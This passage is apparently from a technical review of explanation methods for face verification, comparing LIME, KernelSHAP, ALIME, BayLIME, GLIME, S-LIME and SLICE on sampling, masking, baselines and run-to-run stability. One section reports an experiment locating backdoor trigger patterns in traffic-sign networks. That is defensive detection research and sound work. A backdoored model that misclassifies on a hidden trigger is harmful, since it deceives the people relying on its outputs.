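| 8 | 1 | infinite | 1.00 |

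LIME gives more weight to masks that leave most of the face visible, while KernelSHAP gives equally high weight to masks that show nearly all of the face and masks that hide nearly all of it. A mask with one visible region shows what that region contributes alone, and a mask with one hidden region shows what that region adds to all the others. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, an earlier paper from 2016 on the connection between the two methods, compared the kernels and found that they divide non-linear effects considerably differently.

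LIME's random sampling moves its explanations further from Shapley values. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) shows that LIME's chance of drawing a mask with a given number of visible superpixels is inversely proportional to that mask's weight in the Shapley formula. With 20 superpixels, 18 per cent of LIME's masks show exactly ten, where the Shapley weight is lowest, and only about one in 52,000 shows a single superpixel.

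### Why KernelSHAP usually has to sample

M regions have 2ᴹ coalitions, so each added region doubles the time an exact calculation takes. At 1,000 comparisons per second, the 256 coalitions of eight facial parts take about a quarter of a second. Thirteen parts have 8,192 coalitions and take eight seconds, and 30 parts have about a billion and take 12 days. The 75 superpixels that Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues used for LIME would take more than a trillion years.

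KernelSHAP therefore usually fits the regression to a sample of coalitions, so its values are estimates that can change from run to run. They still sum to the right total because the regression is constrained to make them do so. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran KernelSHAP on a model with 12 features, using 1,500 sampled coalitions for each explanation. The sums matched the model's output to within rounding error in all 3,240 explanations, although the individual values varied between runs. Checking the sum therefore cannot show whether the sample was large enough.

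With eight parts, an analyst can skip sampling and compute all 256 scores. Repeated runs then give identical values if the images, masks and matcher stay the same. The 256 scores also show how the parts interact, so they are worth publishing alongside the eight Shapley values.

### What replaces a hidden region

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For Shapley values, they regard the definition of v(S) as often the most consequential choice. They distinguish three ways to define the score when some features are absent:

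- The single-reference definition fills the hidden regions from one fixed image, such as a black square, a blurred copy or another person's face.
- The marginal definition fills them from many reference images in turn and averages the scores.
- The conditional definition averages the score over inputs that agree with the visible regions, so the filling has to suit the rest of the face.

The marginal and conditional definitions agree for every model only if the features are independent, which facial regions are not. A marginal calculation may put a child's eyes into an old man's face. A conditional one avoids this, but it needs a model of which eyes go with which faces. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, then simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent and, if necessary, that the model is linear. Under both assumptions, it is enough to replace each missing feature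 with its average value, but neither assumption is safe for a face recognition network.

The filling also determines which difference the values explain. Shapley values divide v(N) − v(∅), the gain over a baseline, as *Explaining Deepfake Detection by Analysing Image Matching* (2022) sets out for another face task. If a pair scores 0.7 and a black probe scores 0.1 against the same gallery image, the values sum to 0.6. If the filling is instead a photograph of the gallery person's sister, which scores 0.5, they sum to 0.2. If swapping the sisters' noses never changes the score, the nose gets zero, even though it may get a large value against a black filling. Both explanations can be correct. The second explains why the probe matches better than the sister's photograph, which may be what an investigator wants to know.

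LIME usually fills hidden superpixels with their mean colour, which can leave too much of the picture intact. Rashid and colleagues divided a photograph of an indigo bunting into 84 superpixels and hid random selections of them. When they filled the hidden superpixels with their mean colours, most of the classifier's scores stayed near the top of the range, whereas black filling spread the scores over the whole range. On a face, small mean-coloured patches would leave a coarse mosaic that might still be recognisable. Black filling removes more of the picture, but it creates the artificial edges described earlier.

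### Masking one image or both

If the analyst masks only the probe, v(∅) is the score of a blank image against the gallery photograph. Masking both images makes v(∅) equal to 1, because two fully black images are identical and, as Mery and Morris note, the matching score of identical images is 1. The Shapley values must then sum to s − 1, which is −0.3 for a pair that scores 0.7 and can never be positive, however good the match.

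Hiding a region in both images gives them the same black patch, which creates false similarity. Lu and colleagues avoid this by masking one image at a time. An analyst could also treat each region in each image as a separate player. With eight regions per face, there would be 65,536 coalitions, still few enough to compute, but the baseline would again be a comparison of two blank images.

### Superpixels or named parts

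Superpixels follow edges and colours, so their number and outlines differ between photographs. Named parts, such as "left eye" or "chin", can be compared across people and are few enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. But someone has to choose the parts, and the choice changes the values. Suppose the analyst in the three-region example treats the nose and mouth as one player, the lower face. The eyes and the lower face each score 0.2 alone and 0.7 together, so by symmetry each gets a Shapley value of 0.35. Under the original division, the eyes had 0.3 and the nose and mouth had 0.4 between them, so regrouping alone moves 0.05 from the lower face to the eyes.

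A single broad category can also account for most of the explanation. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) tabulates where positive activation falls for a face recognition network. The category "face", which is listed separately from hair, glasses and the inner mouth, contains 45 to 59 per cent of that activation, depending on the threshold.

Patel's experiment suggests how strongly the description of the input can affect both methods, although it used census data. He trained a random forest to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then kept the model fixed. Before passing ages to the model, he grouped them into three, five or ten bins, of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. In one version with three bins, every age from 44 to 90 became 67. He explained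 the predictions for the same 120 people under every version and compared the changes in the explanations with the variation from rerunning each explainer on the original data.

The value KernelSHAP gave to age changed by more than its run-to-run variation in all six versions, with the median ratio of change to variation between 2.4 and 59. The value LIME gave to age did so in only two. For both methods, the order of the features barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. Someone who looked only at the ranking could therefore miss a large change in the size of age's contribution.

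This doesn't show that LIME is more trustworthy. Its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeated runs, which makes real changes harder to detect. Patel also points out that Shapley values must account for any change in the model's output, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. Binning changes the ages the frozen model receives, so his design cannot separate the effect of a new description from that of a new input. Regrouping facial parts changes only the players, not the photograph, so his effects may not be the same size for faces.

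### Studies on faces

Few published studies apply SHAP to face verification. In *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) use KernelSHAP to rank facial parts, but they explain the embedding of a single photograph. They divide each face into 13 parts, including the background, using landmarks from Google's MediaPipe software. Each part gets 512 Shapley values, one for each number in the embedding. They add up the absolute values to measure the part's importance, rank the parts in each of 200 celebrity photographs, and combine the rankings by a voting method. They do this for two versions of the network FaceNet, trained on different datasets, and keep the top eight parts for each.

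The resulting ranking shows which parts alter the embedding most, but not which ones make two photographs match, because a part can change many of the 512 numbers while its effects on the dot product with a particular gallery embedding cancel out. The top entry for both networks is "B", apparently the background. It may rank first partly because it is large, since the correction for area that Doh and colleagues describe applies to their later maps of pairs, not to this ranking.

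To explain a pair, they drop Shapley values and black out the same part in both images. They black out parts one at a time, and also cumulatively, removing the most influential remaining part at each step. The correction for area divides each change in score by the part's share of one image and then by its share of the other. A part that covers a quarter as much of each image as another part therefore gets 16 times the weight for the same change, so the colours on the map don't show the size of the effect on the score. For the eight selected parts, 256 comparisons would have given exact Shapley values for the matching score itself.

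Doh and colleagues tested the maps by pasting a region from one photograph into the other. The matching score rose, and areas that had counted as dissimilar now mostly counted as similar. The maps also changed in some parts outside the pasted area, such as an eye or a cheek. They attribute this partly to patches that overlapped neighbouring parts and partly to the network's holistic response to faces. Such a response would produce joint effects that separate region scores don't show. They also compared black, white and random-noise masks on a few pairs and found only modest differences, the largest with noise.

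Their follow-up, *Found in Translation* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), compares KernelSHAP with LIME and with MAGE, a method that groups similar responses inside the network. The comparison uses three divisions of the face, two into 13 parts and one into 30. For each method, the researchers hid parts in order from most to least important and recorded the change in the embeddings of 750 images and in the matching scores of 350 pairs. LIME's rankings produced the largest changes for both networks and all three divisions, followed by KernelSHAP's and then MAGE's.

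The researchers suggest that KernelSHAP did less well because it explains individual images and they tested its ranking on others. But LIME also explains individual images, and they pooled its explanations too. A more obvious difference is that they used LIME to explain one number, the sum of the absolute values in the embedding, and KernelSHAP to explain all 512 numbers separately. The experiment therefore varies both the method and the output being explained, and neither output is a matching score. In a survey of 61 people, respondents preferred explanations by named parts to conventional heatmaps, which is evidence that such explanations are easier to read, but not that they are correct.

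Other studies explain face recognition decisions by named parts of the face without using SHAP. *XAIface*, by Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues, describes a toolkit with a module that computes a short embedding for each of several facial patches. The module passes these embeddings to an explainable boosting machine, a classifier whose output is a sum of separate contributions, and can show how much each patch supported the classifier's decision. But the boosting machine classifies the pair of faces separately from ArcFace, the toolkit's main network, so its contributions do not necessarily explain why ArcFace accepted or rejected the pair.

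*Visual and textual explainability for a biometric verification system* (Cascone, Pero and Proença, 2023) mentions SHAP only as related work. Its method cuts each face into nine parts, linked to 21 attributes such as "big nose" and "double chin". For each attribute, an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, turns the relevant part into 4,092 numbers, and the UMAP algorithm reduces these to a point in two dimensions. A classifier given the 21 points for each of two photographs was 89 per cent accurate at determining whether they showed the same person.

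To explain why two people differ, the system ranks the attributes by the distance between the two people's points, and a separate text generator names two distinguishing attributes. Both named attributes were among the five most distant for almost 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with about 5 per cent for two attributes picked at random. However, neither the ranking nor the text generator's choice comes from changing the photographs and observing the classifier's decision. A large distance for "hair colour" therefore shows that the autoencoder encodes the two people's hair differently, but not whether hair affected the decision.

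## Repeated-run tests of LIME, and the remedies in ALIME and BayLIME

An analyst who divides a face into eight named parts can try every possible mask. LIME usually works with dozens of superpixels and tries only a small random sample of the masks, so a second run on the same photograph may produce a different map. Mery and Morris noticed small differences of this kind when they applied LIME to pairs of faces. An examiner who presents such a map as evidence would have trouble defending it if the other side reran the software and a different region ranked highest.

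### What repeated runs measure

In a repeated-run test, the experimenter keeps the image, the model and the settings fixed, draws new random masks, and compares the resulting maps. For a face comparison, the second photograph also has to stay the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) give an example in *BayLIME* with a photograph that a network labelled "Bernese mountain dog". Three runs with 100 masks each gave noticeably different maps. On their machine, 100 masks took about 20 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of masks.

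Researchers measure the agreement between runs in several ways. The Jaccard index compares the sets of top-ranked regions from two runs. It is the number of regions in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no regions in common. Kendall's W compares complete rankings and also ranges from 0 to 1. A third measure is the standard deviation of each coefficient across runs.

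These measures can give conflicting results. In the earlier face with three regions, LIME's equal-weight coefficients were 0.275 for the eyes and 0.175 each for the nose and mouth. With 100 random masks per run, the eyes' coefficient has a standard error of about 0.015, and the eyes come first in practically every run. But the nose and mouth are tied, so which one comes second is random. Two runs have the same top two regions only half the time, and the average Jaccard index is two-thirds. With 10,000 masks, the standard error falls to 0.0015, but the Jaccard index stays at two-thirds. A low index can therefore result from a harmless tie. Zhao and colleagues address this with an additional measure that gives changes of rank more weight when they involve important features.

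### Where the variation comes from

The matcher normally contributes no randomness, since the same two images always get the same score. If its score were exactly a sum of separate contributions from the regions, LIME without a ridge penalty would recover those contributions in every run that had enough different masks. Runs differ because the linear surrogate leaves part of the score unexplained, and each sample of masks spreads this remainder over the regions differently. When all masks count equally and each region has an even chance of being visible, the standard error of a coefficient is about

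2s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors and n is the number of masks. In the three-region example, s is 0.075, which gives the 0.015 above. A poor surrogate fit thus makes the results more sensitive to the sample of masks, and halving the standard error takes four times as many masks.

The number of superpixels affects LIME's fit. Most of its masks hide about half the picture, and the hidden share clusters more tightly around half as the number of superpixels grows. If a model gives nearly the same score to every half-hidden picture, the regression has almost no variation to explain. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 150 photographs divided into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, with ten runs of 1,000 masks at each setting. In one example, a network identified a hyena with a probability of 99.46 per cent. The average map with 50 superpixels highlighted particular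 parts of the picture, but with more superpixels the coefficients became small and nearly uniform.

Their remedy is to choose each mask's visibility rate at random, so that some masks hide very little and others nearly everything, and then to adjust the weights for the change in sampling. This widened the range of scores and improved R² on average. A face matcher whose score drops sharply when half the face is missing would have the same problem.

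Other settings change the explanation without causing variation between runs. In the three-region example, changing the kernel width moved the eyes' coefficient from 0.275 to nearly 0.5, but a repeated-run test at a fixed width would not show this. The replacement colour also affects the result. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) replaced hidden superpixels with black, white, red, blue, yellow or their own average colour, and the Jaccard index between the resulting maps stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 masks. Segmentation can add randomness too, and Tan and colleagues fixed its seed so that each photograph had the same superpixels in every run.

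### How many masks are enough

More masks are the obvious cure for sampling error, and Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, provide a way to work out how many. Their method selects features one at a time. At each step it compares the two strongest candidates and estimates the probability that their order would survive a new sample. If the result is not statistically significant, the method increases the sample from n to

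n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_α and Z_p are the values of the standard normal distribution for the required significance level and for the p-value obtained. For example, if 1,000 masks give a p-value of 0.2 and the analyst requires 0.05, the method asks for about 3,800 masks and starts again.

In 20 runs on one patient from a breast cancer dataset, the average Jaccard index for the top five features rose from 0.59 with LIME to 0.85 with S-LIME. For two patients in a sepsis dataset, where the model had 600 inputs, it rose from 0.26 to 1.0 and from 0.18 to 0.78. These runs could use up to 100,000 samples each. S-LIME needs a limit because no sample is large enough to separate two equally important features, and a face may well have such pairs, such as the left and right eyes.

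Zhou and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty in LIME, namely sampling, the choice of settings and the black-box model. S-LIME controls only the uncertainty from sampling. If the kernel width or the replacement colour is unsuitable, S-LIME makes the resulting map more consistent between runs but does not correct it.

### GLIME and the vanishing weights

In experiments by Tan and colleagues, LIME remained unstable even with a very large sample. For one photograph, two seeds gave maps with a Jaccard index below 0.4, although each run used 16,384 masks, and R² was close to zero. They also ran LIME with ten seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs. At a kernel width of 0.25, the index for the top 20 superpixels was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 masks. This is low, because if a photograph has 40 superpixels, two random lists of 20 have an average index of about one third.

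Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the proximity weights. They measure the distance between a mask and the intact image as a Euclidean distance, whose square is simply the number of hidden superpixels, h. The weight of a mask is then

π = exp(−h / σ²)

With the default width σ = 0.25, this weight is exp(−16h), so a mask that hides one superpixel has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a mask that hides ten of 20 has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two in 100,000 random masks hide at most one of 20 superpixels, so a run with 16,384 masks will probably contain none.

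Almost all the samples therefore have almost no weight in the regression, while the ridge penalty keeps its full strength. The regression minimizes its loss by setting every coefficient close to zero. The resulting surrogate predicts nearly the same score for every mask, so R² approaches zero, and the map ranks tiny coefficients whose order changes with the seed.

An experiment with altered versions of LIME supports this account. At small kernel widths, giving all masks equal weight made the maps more stable. Removing the ridge penalty helped only a little, because the regression barely determines the coefficients with so little effective data. At widths of 1 and 5, the original and both altered versions were about equally stable.

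However, the weights are this small only because Tan and colleagues combined a width of 0.25 with the Euclidean distance. Garreau and Mardaoui, and later Rashid and colleagues, describe a default based on cosine similarity, under which a mask that hides half the superpixels has a weight of 0.50. With 1,000 such masks, a ridge penalty of 1 shrinks a coefficient by less than 1 per cent. Users of the cosine default should still expect sampling error, but not this collapse. Because the weights depend on both the kernel width and the distance measure, analysts should report both.

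GLIME's remedy is to build the weights into the sampling. Its binomial version draws masks that hide fewer superpixels and counts every mask equally. In theory, it approaches the same answer as LIME as the sample grows. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding superpixels. The next table gives the average Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels with 1,024 samples. The second column is derived from Tan and colleagues' formula for the binomial version.

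| Kernel width | Chance that a superpixel is hidden (binomial) | Jaccard index, binomial | Jaccard index, Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The best result in the table, at a width of 0.25, is also the most doubtful, because at that width the formula hides a given superpixel only about once in nine million draws. For a photograph with 40 superpixels, more than 99 per cent of runs with 1,024 masks would contain only copies of the intact picture. If the experiment followed the formula as printed, the maps agreed because the runs contained almost no information about any region. Agreement was much lower at the larger widths, where the masks do hide superpixels.

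GLIME-Gauss avoids this problem, but it describes how the score responds to noise in a region, which may differ from the effect of removing the region.

### ALIME

LIME's usual distance depends only on how many superpixels a mask hides, so hiding five patches of wall counts the same as hiding five patches of face. ALIME uses a learned distance instead. Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019), in *ALIME*, obtain it from a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives slightly corrupted data, compresses them into a short vector and learns to reconstruct the clean original. The space of these short vectors is called the latent space. The procedure has four steps:

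1. Train the autoencoder on the data used to train the model that needs explaining.
2. Generate a large pool of artificial data points from a Gaussian distribution, and compute their latent vectors.
3. For the case to be explained, measure its distance d to each artificial point in the latent space, and keep only the nearest points.
4. Give each of these points a weight of e⁻ᵈ, and fit a linear model to the black-box model's outputs. The coefficients are the explanation.

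Shankaranarayana and Runje wanted to improve stability without simply adding more points, because a large set spread over a wide area can make the surrogate less accurate near the case it explains. Reusing one pool of points for many cases also saves time.

Shankaranarayana and Runje tested ALIME on three medical datasets, with 699 breast cancer patients, 155 hepatitis patients and 583 liver patients. They explained a neural network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons. To measure stability, they ran LIME and ALIME ten times each on a randomly chosen test patient and calculated the standard deviation of every coefficient. They also divided it by the mean coefficient, which is useful because a method could lower the standard deviation just by shrinking all its coefficients. ALIME was more stable than LIME by both measures on all three datasets. Its surrogate also fitted better, with a higher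 R² and a smaller error on the patient being explained. The results appear only as graphs, and Shankaranarayana and Runje call for a more thorough analysis.

There is little independent confirmation. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022), in *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME*, had to reimplement ALIME because its code was not public. They compared it with a variant that uses a decision tree as its surrogate, but not with plain LIME. At its best, ALIME's linear surrogate predicted the same class as the black-box model for 95 per cent of the liver patients, against 82 per cent for the tree. Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half the LIME variants in their survey, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME.

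Shankaranarayana and Runje present ALIME as a method for tabular data, meaning rows of separate measurements such as age or blood pressure, and leave other types of data to future work. ALIME would need changes to work on photographs. Pixel values drawn from a Gaussian look like static, so the artificial points would have to be masked versions of the photograph being explained, and each photograph would need its own pool of them.

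Tan and colleagues made such an adaptation for ImageNet, using a ready-made autoencoder based on VGG16. With 1,024 samples, the Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels was 0.803 at a kernel width of 0.25 and 0.640 at a width of 5. They report that ALIME was more stable than LIME but less stable than GLIME. They also warn that masked images may lie so far from the original in the latent space that their weights become tiny, which would bring back the problem ALIME was meant to solve.

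For faces, the autoencoder's latent vector is different from the matcher's embedding, although papers on ALIME use "embedding" for both. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input, so its latent vector has to retain lighting, pose and background if they take up much of the picture. The matcher learns to tell people apart, so its embedding should exclude these as far as possible. Blacking out a wall in a photograph could therefore move it far from the original in the autoencoder's latent space but barely change the matcher's embedding, while small changes around the eyes could have the opposite effect.

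ALIME uses the latent vector only to decide how much each sample counts. Its explanation is still a list of region weights and does not show what the matcher's embedding contains. If ALIME took the distances from the matcher's embedding instead, the masks that changed the embedding most would count least, though these may be the masks that show which regions the matcher relies on.

### BayLIME

Zhao and colleagues take another approach and combine LIME's estimate with prior knowledge about which features matter. Their method, BayLIME, replaces LIME's regression with Bayesian linear regression. The analyst states an expected coefficient for every region before seeing the scores, and the regression revises these expectations in the light of the scores. The revised coefficients are

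μₙ = (λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹ (λμ₀ + αZᵀWZ β̂)

Here μ₀ holds the expected coefficients and β̂ is LIME's unpenalized weighted least-squares estimate. As before, Z contains the masks and W their proximity weights. The prior has precision λ (one divided by its variance), and α is the precision of the scores around the linear model.

If μ₀ is zero, the formula reduces to LIME's ridge regression with a penalty of λ/α. Ordinary LIME can therefore be seen as having a prior that no region matters. In GLIME's experiments, the data had so little weight that LIME defaulted to this prior.

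For a single coefficient, the formula becomes a weighted average:

posterior = [λ / (λ + p)] × prior + [p / (λ + p)] × new estimate

where p is the precision of the new estimate. If n masks have the same proximity weight w and each shows the region with a probability of one half, p is about αwn/2. More masks therefore shift the result towards the new data.

Suppose the prior mean for the eyes' coefficient is 0.3, with the same precision as the data. One run of LIME gives a coefficient of −0.1 and another gives 0.3. The posterior means are (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.1 and (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The gap between the runs has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2, and both coefficients are now positive, which indicates that the eyes support the match.

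If the analyst instead uses a prior of −0.5, the posteriors become −0.3 and −0.1. The gap is again 0.2, but both runs now count the eyes as evidence against the match. The prior's value cancels out in the subtraction, and only its precision affects the gap. A repeated-run test therefore can't distinguish a good prior from a bad one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

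BayLIME has three options, which differ in how much the analyst has to supply.

| Option | Prior mean μ₀ | Prior precision λ | Data precision α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative prior | zero | estimated from the data | estimated from the data |
| Partial prior | supplied | supplied | estimated from the data |
| Full prior | supplied | supplied | supplied |

### What the BayLIME experiments found

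To test consistency, Zhao and colleagues used each method to explain the same case from a dataset of Boston house prices 200 times. They took the prior from LIME's average explanation of similar cases. With fewer than about 200 samples per run, agreement between runs, measured by Kendall's W, was very low for LIME. BayLIME with a non-informative prior did no better, so Bayesian regression alone did not improve consistency. Partial and full priors raised the agreement, especially when the analyst gave the prior more weight. Tests with images showed the same patterns.

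In some of these tests, adding data at first made BayLIME less consistent. With almost no data, every run returns the prior, so the runs agree almost perfectly even though the method has learned almost nothing about the model. As the sample grows, random differences between samples affect the results, and agreement recovers only when the sample is large enough to give a stable estimate on its own.

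In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths and measured how much the explanation changed relative to the change in width. They used a large sample size, such as 1,000, to limit sampling error. Informative priors clearly reduced the sensitivity to the kernel, while the version with non-informative priors behaved like LIME. The reduction follows from the formula because the prior does not depend on the kernel, so a wrong prior would have reduced the sensitivity too.

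Tests of fidelity are more informative because a wrong prior can fail them. In one set, the researchers took the prior from Grad-CAM and ran deletion and insertion tests on three networks, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each sample size. BayLIME did better than LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM with roughly 100 to 400 masks, and its advantage over LIME shrank as the number of masks grew. The researchers set the prior's precision, λ, by a rule of thumb that treats each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer as a kind of masked image. For the Inception V3 network, 2,048 maps of 8 by 8 values and an input 299 pixels wide gave λ = 2,048 × 8/299 = 54.8.

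The strongest test used two traffic-sign networks with a backdoor, a small pattern that makes a network misclassify any picture containing it. The researchers knew where the pattern was, which gave them the ground truth that face comparisons usually lack. They took the prior from NeuralCleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such patterns. To measure how well the highlighted area matched the true pattern, they divided the area the two shared by the total area the two covered.

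| Method | Overlap, BadNet network | Overlap, TrojanAttack network |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

These averages cover 500 images. For BadNet, the reconstructed pattern did not overlap the true one but lay close to it. The researchers spread its importance over the surrounding area before using it as a prior, and BayLIME then did slightly better than LIME. A prior can therefore help even if it is inaccurate. However, the gains were only about 5 and 6 per cent, and both priors highlighted roughly the right place. The experiment did not include a prior that highlighted the wrong part of the picture.

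### A prior for two faces

For a face matcher, the prior would need an expected coefficient for every region of the masked photograph, with the correct sign and in units of the matching score. It would also need a precision, which sets how many masks it takes to outweigh the expected coefficients. All three sources that Zhao and colleagues used for priors have problems here.

Explanations of similar cases would have to use named facial parts, since superpixels differ from one photograph to the next. It is also unclear which pairs count as similar. An average over genuine pairs may be wrong for a pair of photographs of different people. If the analyst uses different priors for accepted and rejected pairs, the map will partly reflect the decision it is supposed to explain.

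Even for genuine pairs, the average may hide what is unusual about a particular pair. In the earlier example, hiding Anna's yawning mouth raised her matching score from 0.96 to 1.00, so the mouth had an effect of −0.04. If mouths usually contribute +0.04 and the prior has the same precision as the data, the posterior mean is zero. Repeated runs would then tend to show the mouth as irrelevant, although it was the only region that counted against the match.

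Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network, which most commercial products don't allow. Its standard maps contain no negative values, so they cannot represent evidence against a match. John and colleagues found that it tends to mark the centre of the face, so it would pull every map towards the nose, and the results would look stable and plausible.

NeuralCleanse looks for hidden triggers and would be of use only if someone suspected that the matcher had a backdoor.

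Neither original paper tested its method on pairs of faces. Shankaranarayana and Runje tested ALIME on tabular medical data, and Zhao and colleagues tested BayLIME on tabular data, ImageNet photographs and traffic signs. A suitable experiment for BayLIME would resemble the backdoor experiment. Researchers could replace the nose in one of two otherwise identical photographs, as in the inpainting game, give BayLIME a prior that favours the eyes, and count how many masks it needs before it ranks the nose highest.

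## SLICE and its independent reproduction

BayLIME makes repeated runs agree by adding prior expectations from outside the data. *SLICE* (Stabilized LIME for Consistent Explanations; Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) stabilises LIME without a prior. It drops the regions whose effect is uncertain and blurs regions instead of blacking them out.

### Two ways for runs to disagree

Bora and colleagues distinguish two faults in LIME's repeated runs. A superpixel's coefficient may change sign between runs, and the superpixels' order of importance may change. They illustrate both with a photograph that a network labelled "Egyptian cat" with a probability of 0.45. LIME marked some superpixels as evidence for the label in one run and as evidence against it in another.

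For a face comparison, a change of sign is usually worse than a change in rank. If the chin drops from third place to fourth, the explanation is much the same, but if it changes from evidence for the match to evidence against it, an examiner cannot use that part of the map.

SLICE measures the first fault by sign entropy. If a coefficient is positive with probability p, its sign entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

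The entropy is 0 when the sign never changes and 1 when both signs are equally likely. For a coefficient that is positive in 90 per cent of runs, the two terms are 0.137 and 0.332, so the entropy is about 0.47. The entropy doesn't depend on the coefficient's size, so a coefficient that alternates between 0.001 and −0.001 has the same entropy as one that alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, although the first hardly matters.

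### Dropping regions with an uncertain sign

Running LIME many times to find the unstable regions would be slow, so SLICE estimates the variation from a single set of masked images:

1. Mask the image at random many times and record the model's score for each version.
2. Draw 10,000 bootstrap samples, which are new datasets made by picking rows from the original one at random, with repeats allowed.
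3. Fit a ridge regression to each sample. Every superpixel now has 10,000 coefficients.
4. Estimate the distribution of each superpixel's coefficients and calculate the sign entropy.
5. Drop every superpixel whose entropy is above zero, and repeat the procedure with the rest.

The procedure ends when a set number of further rounds drop nothing more, or when it reaches the round limit, ten by default. If this would remove every superpixel, SLICE keeps them all and relies on the blur alone. This happened in only one of the 200 combinations of image and network that Bora and colleagues tried.

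A cut-off of zero is very strict. If one simply counts signs, a single negative value among 10,000 is enough to drop a superpixel that is otherwise always positive. For roughly normal coefficients, a superpixel then has an even chance of surviving only if its coefficient is about 3.8 standard errors from zero. (Bora and colleagues smooth the distribution before they calculate the probabilities. If they smooth with Gaussian curves, whose tails never quite reach zero, the exact cut-off depends on how the software rounds.)

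Whether SLICE keeps a region therefore depends on the number of masks as well as on the model. Suppose a region has a true coefficient of 0.02 and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. By the formula in the previous section, 500 masks give a standard error of 0.009, so the coefficient is only 2.2 standard errors from zero and SLICE will almost certainly drop the region. With 2,000 masks, the coefficient is 4.5 standard errors from zero and SLICE will usually keep the region. Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's coefficients approach fixed limits as the number of masks grows, so a large enough sample would reveal the sign of any region whose limit is not zero. A region's absence means that the sample did not determine its sign, not that the region has no effect.

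### Choosing the blur

The version of LIME that Bora and colleagues tested hides a superpixel by turning it black. They suspect that the resulting images are too far from the original for a local explanation, so they replace the black patch with a Gaussian-blurred copy of the same superpixel. A larger standard deviation σ gives a stronger blur. In their example, black patches gave the widest spread of scores, and a blur with σ = 0.1 gave the narrowest.

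SLICE chooses σ separately for each combination of image and model. It fits a linear surrogate at each strength and keeps the strength with the highest adjusted R²,

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

where n is the number of masked images and k the number of superpixels. With 500 images, 50 superpixels and an R² of 0.60, the adjusted value is 0.56. The adjustment matters when models have different numbers of predictors. For a single photograph, n and k are normally the same at every blur strength, so the strength with the highest R² wins either way.

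Bora and colleagues want a blur that changes the scores enough for the surrogate to learn from them, but R² does not measure how much the scores change. R² is 1 even when all the scores lie between 0.700 and 0.701, provided the regions' effects add up perfectly. The criterion probably favours weak blur, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

The blur in these experiments was weak. The illustrated strengths (σ) run from 0.1 to 1, and the blur mixes pixels within a 5 by 5 window. If σ is in pixels, as is usual, then at σ = 1 each pixel keeps 16 per cent of its own value and takes the rest from the other pixels in the window. At σ = 0.1 the neighbours' combined weight is about 10⁻²¹, so the "hidden" superpixel is unchanged.

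With such a blur, a coefficient describes how the score changes when a region loses some fine detail. That may be a sound local explanation, but it does not show what would happen without the region, which is what most readers want to know. GLIME-Gauss, from Tan and colleagues, has the same limitation.

### Regions that matter only in combination

An uncertain sign can also come from an interaction, in which case the dropped region may be important. Suppose a face has only two regions, and a matcher gives these scores:

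| Visible regions | Matching score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 |
| mouth | 0.1 |
| eyes | 0.5 |
| eyes and mouth | 0.6 |

The mouth adds 0.1 to the match score when the eyes are visible and subtracts 0.1 when they are hidden. With black patches and equal weights, its average effect is zero, so the sign of its estimated effect varies at random from sample to sample. SLICE will therefore almost always drop the mouth, however many masks it uses. But with a threshold of 0.55, the matcher accepts the whole face and rejects it when the mouth is hidden.

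The paper's text and its printed algorithm differ on what happens after SLICE drops a superpixel. In the text, SLICE stops masking the superpixel, so it stays visible in later rounds. The algorithm only deletes the superpixel's column from the data and keeps the old scores. In the example, the eyes' coefficient becomes 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 under the first version, but under the second it stays at 0.4, the average over images with and without the mouth.

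The adaptive blur weakens this objection considerably. Suppose a slight blur removes a tenth of each region's contribution and the score changes in proportion. The eyes then always keep at least nine tenths of their contribution, and the mouth's coefficient is 0.009. This is close to the 0.01 by which the score would fall if only the mouth were blurred, and its sign is stable, so SLICE keeps the mouth. This works because the eyes are never removed, which also means the explanation cannot show how the matcher would treat someone in dark glasses.

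### The consistency measure

To compare methods, Bora and colleagues combine the two faults in one number:

consistency = (1 − average sign entropy) × average rank similarity

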